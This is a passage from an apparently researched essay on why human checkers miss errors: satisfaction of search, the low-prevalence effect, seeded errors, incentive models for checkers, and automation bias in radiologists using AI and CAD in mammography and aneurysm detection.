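A narrow task does not always produce this effect. Hults and colleagues describe another study by Williams's group, in which radiologists read abdominal CT scans after the researchers told them that the patients were either liver or kidney donors. The radiologists searched the relevant organ more thoroughly, but they were not significantly better at finding abnormalities there than in the other organ. They found 44% of the abnormalities overall. Radiologists may be more likely to check a scan for any abnormality when they know the patient is a donor than when they are told to mark nodules.

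Research outside radiology gives little reason to expect experts to do much better. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 studies with 1,153 participants, in which 62% of novices and 56% of experts missed the unexpected object, a difference that could be due to chance. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) found that professional fingerprint analysts missed a large gorilla hidden in a print more often than novices did. They attributed this to expertise, because the analysts had learned to filter out whatever was irrelevant to matching the prints. Checking a draft also involves comparing two things, and practice at such comparisons may narrow attention in the same way.

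### Loosely defined targets

Someone checking an AI output expects errors but has only a vague idea of what they will be. Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill (2017), in *How did I miss that?*, designed a laboratory task for this kind of search. They were interested in the practical problem of incidental findings, which are abnormalities unrelated to the reason for the scan. They cite a review that found these in 24% of a mixed collection of cases. The gorilla seemed a poor model of these findings because no radiologist looks for one, whereas radiologists know they should report a tumour on a scan ordered for pneumonia.

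Wolfe and colleagues call the task mixed hybrid search. Twelve volunteers memorised three specific objects, such as a particular rabbit, and three categories, such as furniture. They then searched displays of up to 16 photographs for any of the six. They missed 9% of the specific objects and 27% of the category objects. When category objects made up only a fifth of the targets, as might happen with incidental findings, the volunteers missed 5% of the specific objects and 37.5% of the category objects.

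A likely reason is how people decide when to stop searching. They learn from experience how long it usually takes to find a target, and specific objects are quicker to find. If people base their search time on the quick finds, they will often give up before recognising a target that takes longer.

In another experiment, a display could contain two targets. Finding a specific object did not make people more likely to miss a category object, so satisfaction of search did not cause these misses. When a display contained two category objects, people found both 57% of the time, more than the 42% predicted from their success with single category objects. Finding one may have reminded them to look for the other. Wolfe and colleagues present the task as a model and do not claim to have shown that radiologists miss incidental findings for the same reason.

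A draft report could create a similar mixture, since its sentences would be specific targets and its omissions a very broad category. A checker who gets used to the pace of verifying sentences may finish before searching properly for omissions.

### Two predictions for checking AI outputs

Research on satisfaction of search suggests that a checker who corrects one error will be more likely to miss the next. Researchers could test this directly with Berbaum's method by preparing two versions of an AI draft for the same image. Both would contain the same subtle error, and one would also contain an obvious false statement. The researchers would compare how often checkers caught the subtle error in each version. They would also need to count unnecessary corrections, to see whether a first correction made checkers less willing to object again.

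The prediction could fail because a false statement gives a checker good reason to distrust the rest of the draft, whereas a nodule usually gives a radiologist little reason to expect a broken rib. If people search longer when they expect another target, finding an obvious error might make them more careful. The effect could also depend on checkers' experience with the system, since someone who rarely sees two errors in a draft would have reason to stop after one.

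The breast-mass experiment and mixed hybrid search suggest a second prediction, that checkers will look for the topics a draft covers and more easily miss omissions on other topics. To test this, researchers could pair one chest X-ray with two accurate but incomplete drafts that omit the same lung nodule. One draft would describe the lungs in detail, and the other would describe mainly the heart and ribs. If the prediction is right, checkers will miss the nodule more often with the draft about the heart and ribs. The study of liver and kidney donors suggests that the difference might be small or absent.

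No published experiment appears to have tested either prediction on AI outputs. The closest evidence concerns people reading reports without the images. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) gave 90 physicians, none of them radiologists, four radiology reports and asked them to describe any abnormalities. One report contained a sentence that did not belong. For half of the physicians, it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, and 75% noticed it. For the other half, the sentence described a normal eye examination in the middle of a description of the bones, and only 22% noticed it.

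Some physicians may have noticed the eye examination but not mentioned it because it described nothing abnormal. Even so, the large difference suggests that a misplaced sentence is easier to overlook when it sounds like part of a medical report, as false statements in AI drafts usually do.

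## What happens to checking when errors are rare?

Most of the experiments described so far gave people many targets to find. Manning's 45 chest images, for instance, contained 33 nodules. Someone checking a good AI system, however, may approve dozens of correct drafts before seeing a faulty one. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

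### Rare targets in the laboratory and the clinic

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search pictures somewhat like the ones airport baggage screeners see. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007).

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, 100 of which contain an error. A manager who tested a checker on a set in which half the outputs were wrong might measure a 7% miss rate and expect 7 errors to get through. The laboratory result suggests that the same checker would miss 30% when errors are this rare, letting 30 through. A more accurate AI system is still worth having, because if half of the 10,000 outputs were wrong, the checker would miss 350 errors even at the 7% rate.

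In the closest test on working radiologists, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast screening workflow over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. The 14 radiologists missed 15 of the 50 added cancers (30%). Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

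The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. A false alarm in the laboratory would not have sent a woman for needless tests, and that alone might have made the radiologists more willing to report cancer. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, because radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real.

Airport screeners also miss more threats when threats are rare, according to a study by Wolfe's group cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). Results from a luggage-screening game suggest that the frequency of each type of target matters as well as the overall frequency. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27%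 of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare items were different objects from the common ones, so some may have been harder to recognise. Still, an AI system that makes some mistake in 5% of its reports might confuse left and right in only one report in a thousand, and checkers could be bad at catching that mistake.

### Studies that found no effect

In 2003, David Gur and his colleagues varied prevalence in a laboratory study of radiologists and found no significant effect on accuracy. Evans and colleagues point out that Gur measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which can stay the same even if readers adopt a stricter criterion and miss more disease. When Gur's group reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way that fitted a shift in the decision criterion. Willis (2012) gave a similar explanation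 for junior doctors reading X-rays, whose sensitivity and specificity seemed to vary with prevalence, most plausibly because they adjusted their threshold based on earlier cases.

In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues tested the effect of radiologists' expectations separately from how common abnormalities actually were. Three groups totalling 22 experienced radiologists read the same 30 chest images. Each group expected a different number of abnormalities. According to Health Imaging's *Radiologists accuracy unaffected by expected findings*, the researchers found no evidence that these expectations affected the radiologists' skill. But half the images were abnormal, so the study could not show what happens after a long run of normal ones.

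In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices did not miss more lesions when the lesions were rare, a result that is harder to explain away. The researchers suggest that their task may have been too easy for the effect to appear, since people made few errors overall. These studies better support the view that rarity changes how much evidence people demand than the view that it makes them less able to see lesions.

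### A stricter criterion and an earlier stop

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes the leading explanation, which Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in 2010. When targets are rare, people adopt a stricter decision criterion, which would produce more decision errors. They also give up sooner when they have found nothing, which would produce more search errors.

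A stricter criterion can be perfectly rational. Decision theory sets the best criterion according to how common targets are and what each kind of mistake costs, as Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) note in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*. If correct decisions cost nothing, a checker should flag an output when the evidence is more than

(1 − prevalence) / prevalence × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

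times as likely to arise from a faulty output as from a correct one. With equal costs, this threshold is 1 when half the outputs are wrong and 99 when 1% are. It returns to 1 only if a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm. A missed cancer might well cost that much, so a criterion that suits everyday life can be far too strict for screening.

However, leniency also increases false alarms. In Evans's study, they rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, though this difference could be due to chance. If the rates for a checker of the 10,000 AI outputs changed by the same amounts, the checker would catch 18 more of the 100 errors but wrongly flag 693 more of the 9,900 correct outputs, or about 38 for each extra error caught.

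Fleck and Mitroff proposed as a third cause that people see the target but have already pressed the wrong button. They asked 20 people to search for tools among other objects and let half the volunteers correct their previous answer. When 2% of the pictures contained a tool, this group missed 27% of the tools at first, but only 10% after corrections. The other group, which couldn't correct its answers, missed 31%.

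An undo button would be a simple remedy for anyone who approves AI outputs at speed. It would probably help less with slower work, because Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers averaged under three seconds per picture, whereas radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. It also doesn't always work. Kosovicheva and colleagues showed people road scenes for a third of a second each and asked whether they contained a hazard. The share of hazards people missed was more than twice as high when hazards appeared in 4% of clips as when they appeared in 50%, and the effect persisted when people could correct their answers.

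### Why warnings and training do little

Fleck and Mitroff warned their volunteers that tools would be rare and that they should resist answering "absent" automatically, but those without a correction key still missed 31% of the tools. Kosovicheva and colleagues told some participants about the low-prevalence effect before they watched the road clips, but this did not reduce the effect.

Ordinary professional training evidently does not remove the effect either, since Evans's radiologists had 5 to 30 years' experience. People seem to decide how much evidence they need before reporting a target, and how long to search, based on the cases they have just seen, and a warning doesn't change those cases. Becker and colleagues list other remedies that failed, including making people wait before they answer and showing them the picture in two halves. Recording people on video improved detection overall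 but did not shrink the gap between rare and common targets.

In Kosovicheva's experiments, people's tendency to miss rare targets depended on learning after each clip whether they had been right. In other research that the team describes, people who got no feedback erred the other way, calling ambiguous patches blue when blue patches became scarce. A checker who rarely learns the outcome might likewise start objecting to trivial faults. But Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers got no feedback and still missed rare targets, so withholding feedback does not reliably prevent misses.

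### Do checkers get worse over a session?

In classic vigilance experiments, people watch for occasional signals over a long period and do worse when the signals are rarer. Wolfe notes that those signals appeared only briefly, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. An AI draft also stays available until the checker moves on.

A UK trial in more than a million women tested whether vigilance mattered in breast screening. Two readers examine each woman's mammograms, usually working through a batch in the same order. If both become less alert towards the end, they are more likely to miss cancers in the same women. Sian Taylor-Phillips and her colleagues had the second reader go through some batches in reverse, so that any lapses would affect different women. This did not significantly change how many cancers the readers detected.

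The trial shows that reversing the order did not help, but it does not show that alertness never declines. Kunar and colleagues cite research by the same group suggesting that mammogram readers may not show the usual decline, perhaps because looking for cancer is motivating in itself. People who check descriptions of shop products would probably lack that motivation.

### Can motivation help?

Kunar and colleagues tried several ways of motivating people with no medical training to find cancers in mammograms. Only 20 of the 500 images (4%) showed a cancer. Each condition had 20 participants. After every block of trials, the researchers told one group that they were missing about 40% of cancers while most people missed 20%, regardless of their actual performance. This group then missed fewer cancers than a group given no feedback, but also raised more false alarms. Their ability to tell images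 with cancer from those without had not changed, so the false feedback had mainly made them more willing to report cancer. Telling people that they were doing better than average had no effect.

The researchers then gave people negative feedback about both misses and false alarms, hoping to reduce both. False alarms rose, and misses did not fall significantly. A signed pledge to search carefully reduced misses when people looked for letters but not when they looked for cancers. An emotive passage about the medical importance of the task reduced missed cancers without a detectable rise in false alarms.

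The passage is the more practical remedy, because an employer who invented bad results would presumably lose the checkers' trust. But participants read it only once, before a single session, and nobody knows whether it would still work after a month of checking.

### Changing the feedback and asking for probabilities

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that changed what people experienced instead of what they were told. It ran on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants judged whether white blood cells were blasts, a cancerous type. For one-third of the images, participants saw the correct answer after responding. Blasts appeared in 20% of these feedback images for some participants and in 50% for others. The remaining two-thirds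 came without feedback, and 20% of them showed blasts for all participants.

When blasts made up 20% of the images in both streams, individual participants missed about 35–40% of the blasts in the images without feedback. Raising the share to 50% in the feedback stream reduced these misses but increased false alarms, leaving the two kinds of error more evenly balanced. It also raised the share of blasts across all images from 20% to 30%, so the experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of seeing more blasts.

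Epping and colleagues also asked half of the participants for a probability instead of a yes or no. Averaging nine people's probabilities missed far fewer blasts than counting nine yes-or-no votes, which missed 28% when blasts made up 20% of the feedback stream. An answer of "40%" records a suspicion that a "no" would leave out.

The averaged probabilities were still too low after the researchers had adjusted each person's answers separately. Of the images that the group rated between about 29% and 43% likely to be blasts, roughly three-quarters were blasts. The researchers corrected this with a formula fitted to the feedback images, whose answers they knew:

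ln(f / (1 − f)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

Here p is the group's probability, f is the corrected one, and α and β are numbers chosen to match the known answers. If both were 1, a probability of 35% would become 59%, and the group's answer for that image would change from "no" to "yes". After this correction, the group missed about 9% of blasts, with about 3% false alarms. Correcting only each person's answers had raised individual misses to around 60%.

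Without such a correction, adding more people does not solve the problem. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students missed 51% of blasts when blasts made up 10% of the images, and a majority vote of seven students did slightly worse than a single student. If three people each independently catch 49% of targets, their majority vote catches 48.5%.

The same approach could work for AI outputs. Checkers would estimate the probability that a draft contains an error, and the organisation would correct those estimates using drafts whose errors it already knew. However, nobody in the study was checking an AI's work, and blasts, at 20%, were much more common than errors would be in a good system's output.

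### Seeded errors

Airports already place known targets among real cases, a practice called threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a gun or an explosive into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. When the screener spots it, the system reveals that the threat was fake. Supervisors use the results to monitor screeners, and those who fall below a standard get more training. Becker and colleagues cite research that found higher detection rates in airports with the system than in those without it. Much of the performance data is secret, though, and outsiders can't tell whether the airports differed in other ways.

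Becker and colleagues had students search for a letter T among Ls. In one experiment, 25 of 250 ordinary displays contained a T. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, with feedback, helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays and did not increase false alarms.

The benefit did not clearly extend to letters that were rare or absent in the seeded displays. When students had to search for both T and O and every seeded display contained the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. In a later experiment, four-fifths of the seeded displays contained the same letter. Students' hit rate for that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while the rise for the other letter, from 66.9% to 69.9%, could have been due to chance. Eye-tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had met most often but did not inspect more of the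 display, which may explain the difference.

If an organisation planted only false statements in its AI drafts, checkers would probably get better at catching them but remain just as likely to miss omissions. The planted errors would also need to include several kinds of omitted findings.

Seeding heavily enough to change what checkers expect also takes a lot of work. To raise prevalence from 1% to 10% in the stream of 10,000 outputs, the organisation would have to add 1,000 faulty outputs and do 10% more checking. There may be better uses for that effort. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

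### How to estimate a catch rate

A smaller number of seeds can measure checking even if it does not improve it. Evans's study in effect did this, since the radiologists caught 35 of the 50 cancers that the researchers had inserted, a catch rate of 70%. With only 50 cases, chance could easily have moved that figure. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true catch rates that fit the result:

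(c + z²/2n ± z × √(c(1 − c)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where c is the observed catch rate (0.7), n is the number of seeds (50) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is about 56% to 81%. With 140 catches out of 200 seeds, the interval would narrow to about 63–76%. Judging individuals is much harder. Each of Evans's 14 radiologists saw only three or four of the inserted cancers, and someone who caught three out of four could have a true catch rate anywhere from 30% to 95%.

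The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many real errors checkers missed. If they flag 70 real errors and their catch rate is 70%, there were probably about 100 errors and they missed about 30. Across the interval for 50 seeds, the number missed could range from about 16 to 54.

This estimate assumes that seeded errors are as hard to catch as real ones. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe, in *Errors in visual search*, showed people the same letter displays twice and found that misses of clearly visible targets were almost entirely random. Someone who missed a target the first time was no more likely than usual to miss it the second time. With faint targets, people missed some of the same ones again. Seeding only obvious errors would therefore measure how often a checker lapses at random, but not which errors the checker would never catch.

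Seeding can also distort the measurement, because it makes errors more common and shows checkers what to look for. A catch rate measured with many seeds may overstate how well checkers do in weeks without any. Evans and colleagues limited this problem by adding cases slowly enough that cancer remained rare, and no radiologist reported recognising an added case as an insertion. Epping and colleagues recommend two separate sets of known cases, one that matches the real prevalence to measure performance and one with more targets to give feedback. The organisation also has to remove every seed before anyone acts on the output, as Evans's team did by blocking official reports on their fictitious patients.

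### Paying people to stay vigilant

A checker may also miss rare errors because looking for them is not worth the effort. Rewards can help people find rare targets, although in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* prevalence had a stronger effect than reward. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, argue that rewards become less affordable as AI improves. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, they found that an organisation might rationally delay adopting a better system, rely on AI without checking it, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

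Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, set out a general version of the argument. The AI makes an error with probability p. The checker chooses an amount of effort e, from 0 to 1, at a personal cost c(e), and catches an error with probability q(e). The employer cannot see the effort and pays R for each correct final output. A little more effort increases the checker's expected pay only if the AI was wrong, so the gain is R × p × q′(e), where q′(e) is how quickly effort improves the catch rate. The checker adds effort until this gain equals the extra cost, c′(e), which gives

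R = c′(e) / (p × q′(e)).

Suppose that the catch rate equals effort, q(e) = e, and that effort costs the checker e²/2. The required payment per correct output is then R = e/p, where p is the AI's error rate. To get a catch rate of 70%, the employer must pay 7 per correct output if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, 70 if it is wrong 1% of the time and 700 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. The effort costs the checker only about 0.25 per output in each case. Nearly all the money is paid for outputs that the AI got right by itself. Yin and colleagues prove that more elaborate payments based only on accuracy must also grow without limit as AI errors disappear, although their minimum grows more slowly.

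The argument assumes that the checker cares only about money and effort, knows how often the AI errs, and can never be paid less than zero for an output. Without that last assumption, the employer could pay a fixed wage and fine the checker for each wrong output. At an error rate of 1%, the fine in this example would have to be 70, but fines would be rare, so the checker would expect to lose only 0.21 per output. That expected loss stays the same however good the AI becomes. Radiologists, who can face malpractice suits and usually care about their patients, fit the model less well than anonymous workers paid by the item. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) relaxes another assumption by letting workers misjudge how capable the AI is.

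Yin and colleagues propose paying checkers a bonus for catching seeded errors. If 5% of outputs contain a seeded error and each catch earns 14, the checker in the example again chooses a 70% catch rate. The expected bonus is 0.49 per output, whether the AI errs on 10% of outputs or 0.1%. This works only if checkers can't recognise the seeded errors, since otherwise they would make an effort only on those. Yin and colleagues therefore suggest using mistakes that the AI actually made and people later corrected.

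Another option is to check only the outputs most likely to be wrong. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look. Suppose a rule could select 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs, and those 1,000 contained 80 of the 100 errors. Error prevalence among the selected outputs would be 8%. At a similar prevalence of 10%, Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers missed 19% of targets. With that miss rate, the checker would miss about 15 of the 80 errors, and the other 20 errors would go unchecked. The total of about 35 missed errors is slightly more than the 30 expected from checking everything, but the checker would do a tenth of the work.

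## How do AI suggestions change what radiologists see?

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious regions on a medical image, and the radiologist decides whether each one is a sign of disease. Clinics across the United States adopted CAD for mammography, but in 2015 Constance Lehman's group reported that US radiologists who used it on digital mammograms were no more accurate than those who read without it.

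Radiologists who ran a 2026 study in Milan suspect that the limits of the older technology, which usually get the blame, were only part of the problem, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Readers may also have relied too heavily on the marks or abandoned correct first impressions because of them. *The message matters* (2024), from the psychologist Melina Kunar's group, describes laboratory evidence of such over-reliance. People are less likely to miss a cancer when computer-aided detection (CAD) marks it. When CAD leaves a cancer unmarked or marks the wrong place, people miss it more often than they would have without CAD. False marks also lead to more false alarms, so more healthy women are called back for tests.

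This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion, or its silence, against the evidence available.

### Wrong advice from a simulated AI

The best-known measurement in radiology comes from an experiment Thomas Dratsch and his colleagues published in 2023, which Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?* Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed a new AI product was suggesting a category for each one, but the researchers had simulated the product. To build trust, the researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

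Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 80% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81% to 25% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% for very experienced ones. Correct suggestions may have raised the first figure in each pair, so these drops don't measure how much wrong suggestions reduced accuracy compared with reading without AI.

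Sánchez also points out that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that no patient depended on the answers. The effect may not be limited to AI advice. In another experiment Sánchez describes, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert.

The radiologists in Dratsch's study always had a suggestion to accept or reject. An AI that overlooks a cancer may give the reader no suggestion to assess, which makes its error more like the omission of the nodule in the opening example.

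### Cancers that the AI missed

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested this with a commercial AI system. Ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with AI. An eye-tracker recorded their gaze in both sessions. The AI gave suspicious regions a score of up to 100 and displayed a prompt on those scoring 10 or more.

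The researchers chose the cases so that the AI would often be wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 of the 20 cases without cancer.

Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the typical reader found ten without AI and only five or six with it, a fall in median sensitivity from 71% to 39%. Of the AI's 14 false alarms, the typical reader correctly dismissed three without AI and five or six with it, a rise in median specificity from 21% to 39%.

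Low scores may explain the odd finding that false prompts made readers better at recognising a normal breast. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without AI, but only two did so with AI. The AI displayed three prompts on this mammogram, two with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. If readers took such low scores as reassurance, the higher specificity doesn't show that they would resist a false prompt with a score of 90.

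Every reader worked without AI first, so the results could also reflect something else that changed between the sessions. If readers required stronger evidence before flagging a case in the second session, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, which is the pattern the study found. They had some reason to become stricter, since the typical reader had flagged 11 of the 14 normal cases in the false-alarm group. A comparison group that read the cases twice without AI would have shown how much of the change came from repetition.

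The 140 readings came from ten readers viewing the same 14 cancers, so a few unusual cancers could also have shifted the result considerably. The drop for cancers that another AI system misses might be much smaller or larger than 32 points.

The AI's high error rate may have made the effect smaller than it would be in a clinic. The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, and the readers had little experience with AI, so they had reason to be wary. Paola Clauser, a radiologist who wrote an accompanying editorial, worries about people who are used to an AI system that performs well. She wrote that even experienced radiologists might not notice if its performance changed after a software update (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*).

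Taib and colleagues recommend that vendors set their thresholds to minimise missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false prompts. They also recommend against adding prompts, because the median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no prompts to 34 seconds with four or more. These aims conflict for any given system, since a lower threshold catches more cancers by displaying more prompts, so achieving both would require a more accurate AI.

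### Does the AI narrow the search?

Reports of the study's eye-tracking results agree that readers fixated less often on cancers that the AI missed (0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 without). They disagree about which cases had shorter fixations with AI, averaging 0.54 seconds compared with 0.56. AuntMinnie and the AuntMinnieEurope commentary *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* attribute the shorter fixations to the missed cancers. But in their abstract, Taib and colleagues attribute them to the false alarms. Hall quotes a passage from the full paper that agrees with the abstract, interpreting the result as "a quicker, more superficial review" of false prompts. The shorter fixations therefore almost certainly occurred on the false alarms.

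Both changes were small. Over a 25-second reading, 0.03 fewer fixations a second is less than one fixation. That could hardly explain why the typical reader missed four or five more cancers, unless the lost fixation was usually the one that would have landed on the cancer. Some readers may instead have looked at the cancer and found it somewhat suspicious, but dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. In the 1978 study's terms, a missing AI mark could cause decision errors as well as search errors.

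The eye-tracking data give some evidence against a general effect of session order. Greater familiarity with the cases should have changed readers' fixations whether the AI was right or wrong, but they changed only when it was wrong.

An earlier and larger study found a clearer change in how radiologists searched, along with better performance. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) tracked the gaze of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. With AI, the radiologists looked at 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, but spent 5.4 seconds on the cancers instead of 4.4. Reading time hardly changed. The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, though either rise could have been due to chance.

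Gommers told RSNA in *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) that low scores probably reassured the radiologists and let them move on quickly, while high scores prompted a second look. That habit would produce good results in her study if the AI was usually right, but bad results on the 14 cancers the AI missed in Taib's study. The two studies don't contradict each other, because Gommers and colleagues averaged over all the cancers, while Taib and colleagues separated out the ones the AI had missed.

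AI suggestions don't always narrow a radiologist's search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a small 2026 study of chest X-rays, radiologists found abnormalities sooner when the software displayed boxes around them. They also spent longer on each image and looked at more of the lungs. The boxes may have left them more time to search elsewhere, or prompted them to compare the marked spot with normal tissue, as Carmody's radiologists did.

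### False alarms and experience

Taib's experienced readers rejected more false alarms with AI than without it, but beginners may be easier to mislead. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms (bulges in weakened arteries) on 20 brain scans. Ten scans had at least one false AI finding. Each radiologist read half the scans with AI and half without, then swapped at least four weeks later, which avoids the problem of a fixed order. When AI was available, they examined its marks before the original images.

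Three of the radiologists were trainees with a year or less of experience in neuroradiology. They were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 judgements about the falsely marked places without AI, but in only seven of 30 with it. With AI, they also recommended a follow-up MRI scan in 21 of the 30 judgements, up from nine without it. But they found every aneurysm with AI, compared with only 69% without it.

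Three specialist neuroradiologists were certain in 19 of 30 judgements both with and without AI. Three general radiologists were certain in 18 without AI and 14 with it, a difference that could be chance. With only three people at each level, the study doesn't show that experienced radiologists are immune to the AI's influence. In Dratsch's experiment, very experienced radiologists were less susceptible to that influence but still did much worse when the AI's suggestions were wrong.

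Language models can have a similar effect on trainees. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an October 2026 simulation, residents chose the right management for 84.0% of breast cases when the model's risk estimate was correct and 67.3% when it was wrong. The decline occurred mostly among residents early in their training.

Some people may act on a false alarm they don't believe. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel obliged for legal reasons to follow up on an AI finding even if they doubted it. In that case, the AI has changed the radiologist's decision but not what they see, so better perception would not help.

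Many of the radiologists also assumed the manufacturer had designed the software for high sensitivity, and worried little about aneurysms it might miss. Kim and colleagues selected their cases to study false alarms, so their experiment didn't test that assumption, but Taib's results suggest it could be dangerous.

### How a team can improve while getting worse at checking

AI can increase the total number of cancers that radiologists find even if they become worse at finding the ones it misses. Suppose that the AI catches a share a of all cancers. Radiologists who use it find a share h1 of the cancers it catches and a share h0 of those it misses. The sensitivity of the team is then

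a × h1 + (1 − a) × h0.

Let u1 and u0 be the shares of the same two groups of cancers that radiologists find without AI. The AI raises overall sensitivity if its benefit on the first group outweighs its harm on the second:

a × (h1 − u1) > (1 − a) × (u0 − h0).

The break-even point is

a = (u0 − h0) / ((u0 − h0) + (h1 − u1)).

If we treat the medians in Taib's study as averages, radiologists reading alone found 71% of the cancers that the AI missed (u0 = 0.71), but only 39% when they read with AI (h0 = 0.39). If they find 80% of the cancers that the AI catches when reading alone, and 90% with AI, the break-even point is 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.10), or about 76%. If the AI catches a smaller share of cancers than that, radiologists would find fewer with it than without it.

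The table applies these rates to 1,000 cancers. The first three rows are for an AI system that catches 90% of them, and the last three are for one that catches 65%, the share in Taib's test set.

| AI sensitivity | Group | Cancers | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | AI catches | 900 | 720 | 810 |
| 90% | AI misses | 100 | 71 | 39 |
| 90% | All | 1,000 | 791 | 849 |
| 65% | AI catches | 650 | 520 | 585 |
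| 65% | AI misses | 350 | 249 | 137 |
| 65% | All | 1,000 | 769 | 722 |

The radiologists behave identically in both halves of the table, yet they find 58 more cancers with the better AI than they would alone, and 47 fewer with the worse one. A test set with many AI errors can therefore make a useful system look harmful. An overall average can also hide a severe loss of independent checking. With the better AI, the team would find 810 cancers even if it found none of those the AI missed, which is still more than the 791 that unaided radiologists find.

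In this example, the better AI also flags 900 cancers by itself, more than the 849 that the team finds, because radiologists dismiss 90 cancers that the AI caught and add only 39 that it missed. The radiologists may still be worth having because they also reject false alarms, which sensitivity doesn't measure.

Studies in real screening programmes do show overall gains. In MASAI, a Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, AI took over part of the second reader's work. Sensitivity was 80.5% with this AI-supported reading and 73.8% with standard reading by two people. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports that AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate to about that of breast specialists. Both results are compatible with a low h0.

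Radiologists would rarely see a cancer that the AI had missed. If 5 in every 1,000 women have cancer and the AI catches 90% of cases, it would miss one cancer for every 2,000 women screened. The low-prevalence effect could then make these cancers even harder for radiologists to catch. Kunar and colleagues note that accurate CAD reduces the low-prevalence effect, but inaccurate CAD increases the number of cancers people miss.

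### Does it help to read the image first?

If an AI's marks shape the search, one remedy is to withhold them until the radiologist has reached a conclusion. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (2024) cites experiments in which CAD did the most harm when its marks appeared at the start. Other researchers have objected that radiologists who know the marks are coming might rely on them and search less carefully.

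*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared three ways of showing CAD marks to people searching mammograms in which cancer was rare. One group saw the marks immediately. Another searched first and could then choose whether to see them. The third searched first, then always saw the marks and had to confirm or change their answer. The third group missed the fewest cancers overall, without raising more false alarms. This suggests that the worry about people searching less carefully when they have CAD as a safety net was misplaced.

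However, people who searched before seeing CAD's marks missed 11% of the cancers that CAD had correctly marked, compared with 6% for those who saw the marks immediately. Some may have stuck to their first answer even after seeing the correct mark.

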